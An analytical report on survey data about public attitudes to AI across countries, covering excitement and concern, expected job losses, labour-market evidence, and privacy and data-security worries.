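| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | Great Britain | 32-country average |
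|---|---|---|
| Products and services using AI make me excited | 29% | 51% |
| They make me nervous | 62% | 50% |
| They have changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years | 35% | 54% |
| I trust AI not to discriminate or show bias | 38% | 55% |
| AI saved me time at work in the past year (workers only) | 45% | 62% |

Britons' excitement about AI fell by 8 points in one year. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products also fell, from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype. It groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as English-speaking countries that are anxious about AI.

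Brazil's ranking varies widely between polls. It was among the most concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey, yet a poll described by GZERO Media (2026) put it among the four most positive about whether AI would make society better. Latin America as a whole also leans towards excitement in the Ipsos figures. The difference may partly reflect who answered. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Ipsos relies largely on online panels. Such panels tend to miss people with less schooling or little internet access, who are the most likely to be mainly concerned in Pew's data. The questions also differ, and a Brazilian could expect AI to improve society and still be concerned about it.

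### Income and expected growth

A popular explanation for the differences between countries is national wealth. Lippert's report has a chapter on how widespread concern is in high-income countries. In the poll that GZERO Media describes, the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links this optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity. People who lack doctors, good schools and office jobs may see AI as a way to get them, while people who already have them may see it mainly as a threat. Britain fits this explanation, since only 18% of Britons think more use of AI will improve the national economy in the next three to five years.

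Israel and South Korea are exceptions. Both are rich, but in 2025 their people either leaned towards excitement about AI or were evenly balanced between excitement and concern. South Korea is the more surprising case, because 76% of South Koreans told Pew in 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs, the joint highest share of any country surveyed. Even if South Koreans had become somewhat more worried since 2025, people can evidently expect AI to reduce jobs without being highly concerned about it in daily life.

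Differences within countries also weaken this explanation. Pew's 2025 survey found that people with less education were generally more concerned. If prosperity itself made people wary, the better-off people in each country should be the most concerned. The pattern predates ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, from 2020, reports that people with more education were often more likely to see AI as good for society. Education is an imperfect stand-in for income, but the two usually go together.

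So people in rich countries are probably more worried because of something about their countries, not because they have money. Age may explain some of the gap between rich and poor countries, since rich countries tend to have older populations and older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. The kind of work people do may also contribute. TechSpot suggests that people in wealthier regions fear for white-collar jobs in particular, and countries with many office workers have more of those jobs to lose.

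A third possible explanation is that people in poorer countries have heard less about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it in 2025, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, and TechSpot notes that much of this difference arises because other people are more often unsure. Low concern in a poor country may therefore partly mean that many people have not yet formed an opinion. If so, concern there could rise as AI becomes more familiar and more people form one.

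### Trust in government

People may also worry less about AI if they expect their government to keep it under control. In 2025, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks. This explanation fits the countries at the extremes, since Greece was among the most concerned and Israel leaned towards excitement. Pew Research Center also found that individuals who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

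The reason for this link is much less clear. People who like AI may find it easy to trust a regulator because they see little for it to get wrong. Or liking AI and trusting its regulator may both reflect general satisfaction with how the country is run. Pew found that in many countries trust in AI regulation depends on whether respondents support the governing party or coalition.

Pollsters could test fairly cheaply whether trust in the state as a regulator drives feelings about AI by interviewing the same people before and after an election. When a government loses, its supporters should lose some of that trust, and the winners' supporters should gain some. If trust does drive feelings about AI, concern should rise among the losers' supporters and fall among the winners' within months, although the technology will have changed little.

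### Headlines and experience

Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) states that alarming headlines and predictions of mass job losses are "clearly influencing" the American mood. It adds that, according to research, AI causes far fewer job losses than the public thinks. News coverage could plausibly explain this gap, but people may also overestimate job losses for other reasons, such as a manager's warnings or a friend's layoff.

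In every country in Pew's 2025 results, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI, and they were also more likely to be mainly excited about it. This doesn't fit a simple account in which news coverage is the main cause of concern, because the people who had heard most should then be the most concerned. However, TechSpot reports that people with high awareness of AI are more worried about its impact on work. Perhaps news about AI makes people more pessimistic about jobs but not about AI as a whole. A proper test would count alarming stories in each country's media and compare the counts with later changes in the polls.

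Evidence is mixed for the related idea that people worry about what they haven't tried. Britain again fits, because Britons are less likely than average to say that AI has changed their lives or saved them time, and more likely to be nervous. But in the United States, the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned went from 51% to 52%. If trying a chatbot reliably reassured people, concern should have fallen as use grew.

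That comparison does not rule out an effect on individuals. If half of the new users had been mainly concerned, and a quarter of those stopped being so after trying a chatbot, national concern would fall by only 2 percentage points (0.16 × 0.5 × 0.25). Bad news about schools or electricity bills could easily cancel that out. The difference between heavy and light users within a country is no better evidence that using AI reassures people, because people who already like AI are surely quicker to take it up.

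### Habits in answering surveys

Some of the differences between countries could come from how people answer surveys. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, could make people in Asia seem more excited than they are, but it can't explain why more people there say they are excited than nervous, while the reverse is true in North America.

Suppose a share *a* of respondents say yes to everything, and among the rest a share *e* are excited and a share *n* are nervous. The published figures are then:

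excited = a + (1 − a)e

nervous = a + (1 − a)n

If a share a of respondents agree with every statement, and shares e and n of the rest are excited and nervous about AI, the measured gap between excitement and nervousness is (1 − a)(e − n). Respondents who agree with everything therefore shrink the gap but never reverse it. In the Asia-Pacific region, excitement leads by 12 points (64% to 52%). If a fifth of respondents there agreed with everything, the others would be 55% excited and 40% nervous, so correcting for the habit would raise excitement's lead to 15 points. In North America, nervousness leads by 36 points, and the same correction would widen that lead.

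A different habit, preferring the middle answer, could affect responses to Pew's question. In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned in 2025 and at most 30% were mainly excited, so at least 54% said "equally" or gave no answer. That is well above the median of 42% for "equally". Much of South Korea's apparent calm therefore comes from people who did not take a side. But their mixed feelings about daily life seem genuine, because a general preference for neutral answers would have shown up again in 2026, when Pew asked about jobs. "Not much difference" was an option, yet 76% of South Koreans said there would be fewer jobs.

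The interview method also matters. In 2025, Pew interviewed people by phone in most of the rich countries and face to face in the middle-income ones. Israel was the only rich country with face-to-face interviews, and it has also leaned towards excitement more consistently than any other rich country. People may well sound more cheerful in person than on the phone. This can't be the full explanation either, since Brazilians also answered face to face and about half of them were mainly concerned.

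These explanations are hard to separate statistically with only 25 or 37 countries, because income, age, awareness of AI and interview method tend to vary together, and few countries depart from the pattern on any one of them. The published figures are enough to rule out income alone or answering habits alone as the explanation.

### What people hope for

Better medicine is the most lasting hope people have for AI. Medicine and science led the benefits in Arm's 2017 survey. When Pew asked Americans in 2024 about the next 20 years, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 24% for education and 23% for jobs, according to The Next Web.

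Hope weakens when the questions concern patients more directly. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Americans were split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health. About three in ten thought it could improve access to care, but about half expected it to harm the relationship between patients and doctors. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

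People were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides on insurance claims. A translation helps the patient directly, and the patient can often tell when it is wrong, whereas a claim decision can cost the patient money and the insurer has an interest in the outcome. Yam and colleagues also found that large shares of people were unsure about AI's impact on healthcare, so these opinions could still change considerably in either direction.

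Saving time is a more immediate benefit. Ipsos found that 62% of workers across its 32 countries thought AI had saved them time at work in the past 12 months. The figure was 70% among people with high incomes, 60% in middle-income households and 54% in low-income ones. These are workers' own impressions, and they don't show how much time was saved or whether workers gained free time or were given more work.

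Hopes for learning are less common in American polls. Only about a quarter of Americans expected AI to be good for education in 2024, and by October 2026 expectations for schools had become much more negative. A question about "education" probably makes people think of classrooms and of pupils who let a chatbot write their essays. The answers may therefore leave out other uses that adults would consider learning, such as asking a chatbot to explain a tax form or practising Spanish with one.

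In many countries, people's hopes for AI go beyond these uses. Gallup found 25 countries where most aware adults expect AI to improve their daily lives, and 18 where majorities believe it will have a positive impact on their country. Ipsos reports that 66% of people expect AI products to affect their daily lives more in the next three to five years, and 54% say such products have already changed them. The 66% could include people who dread the change, however, because the question is only about its size.

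AI companies can survey their own customers, as Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did in 2026. Such a survey can reach people in many countries and let them describe at length what they want from AI, but it leaves out people who have never used the product or have stopped using it. About half of American adults had not used any chatbot by February 2026. If 60% of users and 30% of non-users were hopeful about AI, even a perfect survey of users would give a figure of 60%, compared with about 45% for all adults. The gap would probably be larger in practice, because enthusiastic users are more likely to agree to take part.

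## What people expect AI to do to jobs

Fewer or different jobs topped the list of AI's drawbacks in Arm's 2017 survey, years before ChatGPT. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, the same share as in 2024, while the combined share who expected little change or were unsure fell.

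| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

The youngest adults used to be more hopeful than middle-aged people but are now just as pessimistic. Gallup found an even faster change when it asked about the next ten years. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share who expect it to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pessimism also rose among people aged 45 to 59, by nine points to 84%.

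Four American polls from 2026 asked about the number of jobs. One is a Fox News poll of registered voters, which Fortune (2026) describes.

| Poll | Period asked about | Fewer jobs | More jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, March | 5 years | about 60% | about 10% |
| Quinnipiac, March | none given | 70% | 7% |
| Gallup, May | 10 years | 79% | not reported |
| Pew, June | 20 years | 71% | 5% |

Pew's figure is lower than Gallup's, although Pew asked about the longest period and should have found the most pessimism if people expected jobs to disappear steadily. The answer options probably explain some of the difference. Pew offered "not sure", which 14% chose, and about 83% of the others who answered expected fewer jobs. In the Fox News poll, about a third of voters thought it was too soon to say.

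### Jobs and inequality in 37 countries

Outside the United States, many more people are undecided. In Pew's 37-country survey, a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 13% expected not much difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were not sure, according to TechSpot. "Fewer" was apparently the most common answer in 34 countries. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected fewer jobs, and in Nigeria 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer.

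АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the same survey, gives the results by country. South Korea and Australia (both 76%) and the United States rank highest, followed by Greece (68%), Canada and Britain (both 61%) and France (60%). In every country Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. The shares expecting a wider gap were highest in South Korea (54%), Australia (52%) and the United States (46%). The share expecting a narrower gap was highest in Pakistan, at only 24%.

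More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (71%) than expect it to widen inequality (46%), so at least a quarter expect job losses without expecting greater inequality. Some of them may think AI will hurt well-paid office workers as much as anyone else, or they may have no view on inequality.

### People's own jobs

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs than Americans are about jobs in general. In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 21% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make it obsolete. Triantoro, a professor at the university's business school, called this the "Workforce Paradox". In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the figures had risen to 70% and 30%, and the gap had grown from 35 to 40 points. The nine-point rise in workers' concern about their own jobs is larger than the two polls'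 margins of error would easily explain, and it followed two years in which that concern had barely changed.

Gallup asks workers how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 18% of 23,717 employees thought this very or somewhat likely in February 2026, up from 15% in 2025. Among employees whose employer had adopted AI, the figure was 23%. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

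The personal-societal gap is the difference between the harm people expect for society and the harm they expect for themselves. It is especially wide among the youngest workers. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 81% of Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. But only 26% of those in work worried about their own job, compared with 34% of millennials, according to Briefly's *30% of Americans worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete*. A student who waits tables may worry less about losing that job to AI than about the career they planned to have next, which a question about their current job would not measure.

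### Why the gap need not be a bias

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without contradicting themselves, so the gap isn't necessarily self-deception. Suppose everyone believes that AI will eliminate one job in ten and that every worker runs the same risk. They will all predict fewer jobs, but each will see a 90% chance of keeping their own, so hardly anyone will call losing it "likely".

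Workers' beliefs about their own jobs are consistent with their beliefs about jobs overall as long as their average personal risk equals the share of jobs they expect to go. The share of workers who believe they will probably lose their job can therefore be at most twice the share of jobs expected to go, because each of these workers adds at least half a job to the expected total. If people expect one job in ten to go, the maximum is 20%.

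Gallup's results can be turned into a rough forecast in the same way. Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that in most waves since 2023 about 3% to 4% of workers thought losing their job very likely. In 2025 half of workers said "not at all likely", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The chances in this table are assumptions about what people mean by each answer:

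| Answer | Share of workers | Assumed chance of losing the job | Expected loss, as a share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Somewhat likely | 14% | 50% | 7.0% |
| Between "somewhat" and "not at all" | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Not at all likely | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

The total is about 14%, so a workforce that answers this way expects technology to eliminate roughly one job in seven within five years. Unless about as many new jobs appear, that is enough to justify predicting a decline in jobs, even though more than four in five workers feel fairly safe.

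The gap has other innocent explanations. Pew asks about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next five, and many older workers will have retired before Pew's 20 years are up. Employers can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 3% of a company's staff retire each year and it replaces only half of them, it will have about 14% fewer jobs after ten years. This would hurt people looking for their first job rather than current staff.

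### Optimism about oneself

To show that people are too optimistic about their own jobs, a researcher needs to ask about equally large changes over the same period. Pew came close in 2015. About two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years, yet 80% of workers expected their own job or profession to still exist in its current form by then. The arithmetic above does not reconcile these answers as easily, because "much of the work" is far more than one job in ten. The answers could still be consistent, since some people may have thought that machines would take over tasks within most jobs but leave the jobs recognisable.

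Psychologists have found the same tendency outside technology too. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their chances of experiencing various life events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves less likely than their peers to experience most of the bad events, including being fired from a job. Individual students may have been right, but as a group they must have underestimated their risk relative to their peers.

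The most direct evidence on automation comes from Germany, where Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner asked workers to estimate how much of their occupation's work machines could already do, and compared the answers with an expert measure. Workers underestimated this share on average, and those in the most automatable occupations underestimated it most. The expert measure makes this a better test than comparing two poll questions. However, employers may not automate every task that a machine can do, so workers might judge their job security correctly while misjudging the technology.

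Workers have some sense of their own exposure. Makridis matched Gallup's respondents to a measure of how many tasks in each occupation a generative model can do at least as well as a person. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their job, and the difference began to widen in early 2026. So the gap probably comes from both the different questions and optimism about oneself. The different questions can explain most of it, though none of these surveys shows how much optimism adds.

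### Faster work and a worse job market

In New Zealand, 57% of workers see AI saving them time, and 58% of people believe it will make the job market worse, according to Ipsos. If workers are as likely as other people to hold that belief about the job market, at least 15% of them, and possibly many more, must hold both views. Among workers, 56% expect AI to change how they do their job within five years, and 23% think it is likely to replace the job entirely.

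The two views are compatible because the same time saving can benefit the worker first and the employer later. If AI lets each employee get 25% more done, a company can produce the same amount with 80% of its staff (1 ÷ 1.25). If lower production costs attract 25% more business, it needs all of them. An office worker who finishes a report early knows that AI saved time, but can't tell whether the company will cut staff or take on more work, and has no control over what competitors do.

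Kemp reports that 65% of employees in American organisations that have adopted AI say it has improved their productivity, but only about one in ten strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Employees of these organisations are also more likely than others to say that their employer is hiring (34% against 28%) and that it is cutting staff (23% against 16%).

The pattern differs at the largest employers. In organisations with at least 10,000 staff that have adopted AI, 33% of employees report cuts and 30% report expansion. In equally large organisations that have not adopted it, the figures are 23% and 36%. Kemp suggests that changes at these companies may shape how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. This seems plausible, since layoffs at famous companies get more news coverage than hiring at small firms. But the comparison does not show that AI caused the cuts, because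 a company under pressure to save money may both adopt AI and dismiss staff.

In most of the surveys that Makridis analysed, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think their job would very likely disappear. Some of this difference must reflect the kind of work they do, because the jobs where AI is most useful are often those where it can do most of the tasks. Familiarity with the tool may also add to the fear, as Makridis thinks. A translator who has watched a chatbot produce a decent draft in ten seconds, for example, may expect less demand for human translators.

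Makridis also finds that good managers reduce this fear. The link between frequent AI use and fear of job loss is 6.8 percentage points weaker among employees who feel most respected at work than among the rest, and this holds when Gallup follows the same people over time. The reduction mainly concerns frequent users, who are 28% of employees in Kemp's data. Even if all of them went from feeling poorly respected to feeling highly respected, the national share of workers who fear for their jobs, roughly 19%, would fall by only about 2 points (0.28 × 6.8). It is therefore misleading for Makridis to call the 6.8 points a large share of that 19%.

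The direction of cause is also uncertain. Someone who hears that layoffs are coming may start to fear for their job and feel less respected in the same month. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in this result. The fear does seem to matter for people's working lives. When the same workers came to think their job was at risk, they reported more burnout and less satisfaction, and were 4 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

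### Job losses so far

Very few laid-off Americans blame AI for losing their jobs. In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words, and 1% named AI or automation (James and Pendell, 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). Employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026. If the 1% applied to all of them, about 19,000 would name AI or automation as the main reason.

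The true effect could be considerably larger. Many respondents mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and a manager may well describe layoffs that way after finding that software can do half a team's work. A survey of laid-off people also misses jobs that employers never advertised.

James and Pendell also found that workers who rarely or never used AI were more likely to have been laid off. Of those out of work after a layoff, 62% had used it once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and industry. They describe regular users as better insulated from layoffs but acknowledge that differences in skill or role could explain the pattern. The sample could also explain it, because Gallup reached only laid-off workers who were still unemployed. If people who know AI tools find new work faster,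 non-users would be overrepresented in that sample even if employers laid off users and non-users at the same rate.

These figures are odd when compared with Makridis's results, because frequent users of AI fear job loss more than others but seem to lose their jobs less often. They may overestimate the danger, or their jobs may be at risk over the next five years but safe for now because employers still need people who can work with the tools.

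The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI can do and compared employment by age before and after late 2022. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The drop was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace tasks and did not appear where it mostly assists people.

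Critics of this finding point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same company, since a firm's general troubles would affect them all. They still found the pattern after leaving out technology firms and computing jobs. This weakens the objection, but companies that save money mainly by not hiring graduates could still produce much of the same result without AI.

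Two other studies from 2025 found little or no effect. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations in the American workforce was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and that the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out any larger than about 1%.

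These results contradict the Stanford study less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% fall among them removes about 1% of its jobs. That would hardly change the national mix of occupations, and it might not show up in an average over workers of all ages either. All three studies also rely on data from 2025 or earlier, before half of American employees used AI at work. On this evidence, AI had not caused mass unemployment by then, but had quite possibly made it harder for young people to get a first job in certain fields, which roughly matches Generation Z's answers to Quinnipiac.

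Research by Sam Manning identified about 6.1 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to adapt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These workers may have the most to lose. Many do administrative and clerical work, about 86% are women, and they tend to be older, with few savings and few other employers nearby. They may also benefit less from AI, since Kemp reports that workers in office support are among the most likely to say it has done little or nothing for their productivity.

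### The public and AI experts

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about work. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to American adults and to 1,013 US-based experts whose work or research relates to AI, publishing the comparison in 2025. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs (73%, compared with 23% of the public) and on the economy (69%, compared with 21%). Stanford HAI also lists employment among the subjects on which the two groups are far apart.

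The experts were about as likely as the public to say that cashiers and journalists would lose jobs to AI, and much more likely to say so of truck drivers (62% against 33%). Their optimism therefore does not come from a belief that AI is weaker than the public thinks. They may expect the economy to create other jobs, or people in most occupations to work alongside AI.

AI experts have no special authority on that question. Knowing how a model works is little help in predicting how many people a hospital or an insurer will employ in 2044, which is closer to a labour economist's subject. Many AI experts also earn their living from the technology and have good reason to feel secure. The public may be generalising from a few well-known layoffs. Pew's figure for the public has risen since then, and the experts may have changed their minds too.

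Executives are the ones who would cut jobs, and in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, cited by TechSpot, 99% of them expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. That share is far higher than the 18% of workers who fear for their own jobs, but an executive who expected to cut a single position could agree. TechSpot also reports that some employers have rehired workers whom they had replaced with AI, after the automation did not work as well as expected.

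### Telling people about the risk

If workers underestimate the risk, accurate information might change what they worry about and what they want from government. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, tested this in three survey experiments with American workers. She told some participants, chosen at random, about the present and future effects of automation at work. The information convinced them that automation threatens American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation.

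Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner studied the effect of telling German respondents how automatable their own occupations were. Those who were told became more concerned about their professional future and expected more change in their working environment. They also became more willing to take further training, by about 5 percentage points in the most automatable occupations.

The two results are compatible. Workers can decide on their own to train, while their opinions about welfare and trade usually belong to a political outlook that a paragraph of statistics is unlikely to change. The kind of information may also matter, because people who see a national forecast can assume that others will be affected, which is harder when the figure is for their own occupation. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they differed in country, message and outcome. A better experiment would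 give some workers the national figure and others the figure for their occupation, then ask everyone about both training and policy. It would also survey them again some months later, because worry prompted by a survey may soon fade.

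## Privacy and data security worries

Americans are about as pessimistic about their personal data as they are about jobs. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 71% of adults expected increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure. Another 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure. Few questions about AI get such one-sided answers, and views of AI's effect on society were much less so in the same February survey.

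Respondents may mean different things by "less secure", though. One may be thinking of a company that trains its next model on private chats, and another of a hacker, an advertiser or a scammer who imitates a relative's voice. Pew counts all of these answers together, but the threats call for different protections. A strong password, for example, does not stop a company from training on chats.

### How data leaves the user

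When someone asks a chatbot to explain a blood test, the app sends the text to the company's servers, where the model writes a reply. The company usually keeps the conversation in the user's account. A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but a small program on the device listens only for a wake word such as "Alexa". When the program detects that word, or something that sounds like it, the speaker sends a recording to the company, which interprets and normally stores it.

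| Worry | Chatbot conversation | Smart speaker | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and training | The company keeps the chat and may train later models on it | The company keeps recordings, and staff may listen to some of them | Strangers read or hear private remarks, or a model repeats them |
| Breaches and theft | A hacker or a software fault exposes stored chats | A hacker steals recordings or takes over the device | Embarrassment, blackmail, identity theft |
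| Surveillance and profiling | The company infers interests or illnesses, or a court demands the chats | Requests reveal purchases and when people are at home | Intrusive advertising, unfair treatment, legal trouble |
| Fraud using AI | A scammer uses leaked details to write a convincing message | A scammer clones a voice from a recording | Stolen money |

Collection is the most common of these, because it happens by default. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats unless the user objected, and some kept chats indefinitely. In the best-known smart speaker case, Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to and transcribe Alexa recordings.

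A model can also reveal text it was trained on. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually printed passages of its training text, including a real person's email address and phone number. The passages they could check matched text from the public web, so the experiment does not show that anyone's chats have leaked in this way.

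Companies can use people's interactions with AI products to profile them, even without a data leak. Umar Iqbal and colleagues (2022) set up Amazon smart speakers for invented users, each with a different interest, and measured what advertisers would pay to reach those users on websites. Some bids were up to 30 times higher than for a user with no history. In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalise advertising. This may reduce trust in chatbots' answers too. Ipsos found 61% of Britons would trust a generative AI tool less if they knew advertisers influenced its answers.

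People who avoid every AI product can still be victims of AI fraud. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee that she had received a call in which she heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing, while a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. A scammer copying a voice is more likely to take it from a social media video than from a smart speaker's recordings, which are much harder to get.

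### Trust in whoever holds the data

Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries found that an average of 47% of people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. The figure is 39% in New Zealand and 37% in Great Britain. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports an average of 48% in an earlier 30-country edition, so there is no sign of a real change. In that edition, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

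"Protect", like "secure", is a broad word. Someone may trust a large company to keep hackers away from their data but not to stop its own advertising department from using it. On average, more people trust AI not to discriminate than trust that their data will be protected, although in Britain the two shares are almost equal.

People have similar doubts about government use of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people are more likely to expect AI to make public services better and more efficient than to expect it to protect personal information. Many respondents were neutral or did not know, which the OECD attributes to a lack of information or experience.

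Worry about health data has probably grown. In Pew's June 2026 survey, by Yam and colleagues, 51% of Americans said AI would worsen the security of patients' health information and 8% said it would improve it, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), on the news site Fingerlakes1.com. In Pew's previous survey on the subject, in 2022, 37% thought AI would worsen the security of patients' records, according to IT-Online. The wording of the two questions may differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap.

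The answers also depend on who would be using the AI. At least half of Americans had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies and the government would handle AI in healthcare, but only a quarter said the same of doctors. A patient may therefore be happy to share a scan with a doctor but unhappy for the doctor's software supplier to have it.

In a 2020 survey, Arm asked people where they wanted AI to process their data. About three-quarters preferred their own device, either for everything or with only crucial data going to the cloud (a company's remote computers). Arm had a commercial interest in that answer, but the preference is strong enough that a more neutral question would probably have produced a majority too.

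The purpose of the data collection also mattered. About two-thirds were comfortable with a security camera that always listened for suspicious noises such as breaking glass. Only a third liked the idea of a television that tracked their eye movements to detect which advertisements interested them. Constant listening is arguably the greater intrusion, but it protects the household, while eye tracking mainly helps advertisers.

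More than a third of Arm's respondents said they would switch to a competitor's product after a hack, and a further third would consider giving up that type of device altogether. Arm wondered whether this was a realistic threat. It is easier to say this in a survey than to buy a new speaker, set it up and teach the rest of the family to use it.

### The privacy calculus

One explanation of why worried people hand over data is that they get something in return. According to the theory of the privacy calculus, people disclose information when the benefit they expect is greater than the risk they expect. In its simplest form, they disclose if

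B > p × L

where B is the value of the benefit, p the chance that something goes wrong and L the loss if it does.

Suppose the person with the blood test values a quick explanation at $20 and would put the damage at $5,000 if the results reached her employer. She uploads the results if she thinks the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $5, but not if she thinks it is 1 in 100, an expected loss of $50. The break-even chance is 0.4% ($20 ÷ $5,000).

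Now suppose she becomes convinced that AI makes her data less secure, and raises her estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. She would join the 71% in Pew's survey, but she would still upload the test because her expected loss would be only $15. More worry changes someone's behaviour only if it moves them past the break-even point.

Health is a clear example of the benefits. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of chatbot users use them to get health information quickly, and 43% to get it at little or no cost. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

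The risks are much harder to estimate. Hardly anyone knows the chance that a particular company will suffer a breach or go bankrupt, and the loss may come years after the benefit. People can also misjudge the risk by considering one chat at a time. One conversation might mention an illness, another an employer and another a street name. Each reveals little alone, but anyone who gets the whole archive can put them together.

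Researchers have tried to measure how much money people think their privacy is worth. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2013) gave gift cards to shoppers at a mall. Of those who received an anonymous $10 card, 52% kept it rather than swap it for a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names. Only about 10% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Both groups had the same two options, but people valued privacy far more when they already had it.

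Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein (2019) found an even larger difference in a survey. The median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give it up. If the value people place on privacy depends this much on whether they already have it, a chatbot company that trains on chats by default will probably face much less resistance than one that has to ask first.

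### The privacy paradox

People who say they care about privacy often give their data away, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt observed it in Berlin in 2001. Participants answered questions about privacy, then shopped online with a sales program that asked many questions, some personal and irrelevant to the purchase. Most answered the program readily, including many who had expressed strong concern about privacy.

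Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne (2007) asked students which personal information they would be willing to give a company. Some weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked the same students for that information, and they gave considerably more than they had said they would.

Small rewards can persuade people to share private information. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza. Students offered pizza were much more willing to give genuine addresses, whatever they had said about privacy. But the addresses belonged to their friends, so the experiment may measure consideration for others as much as the value students put on their own data.

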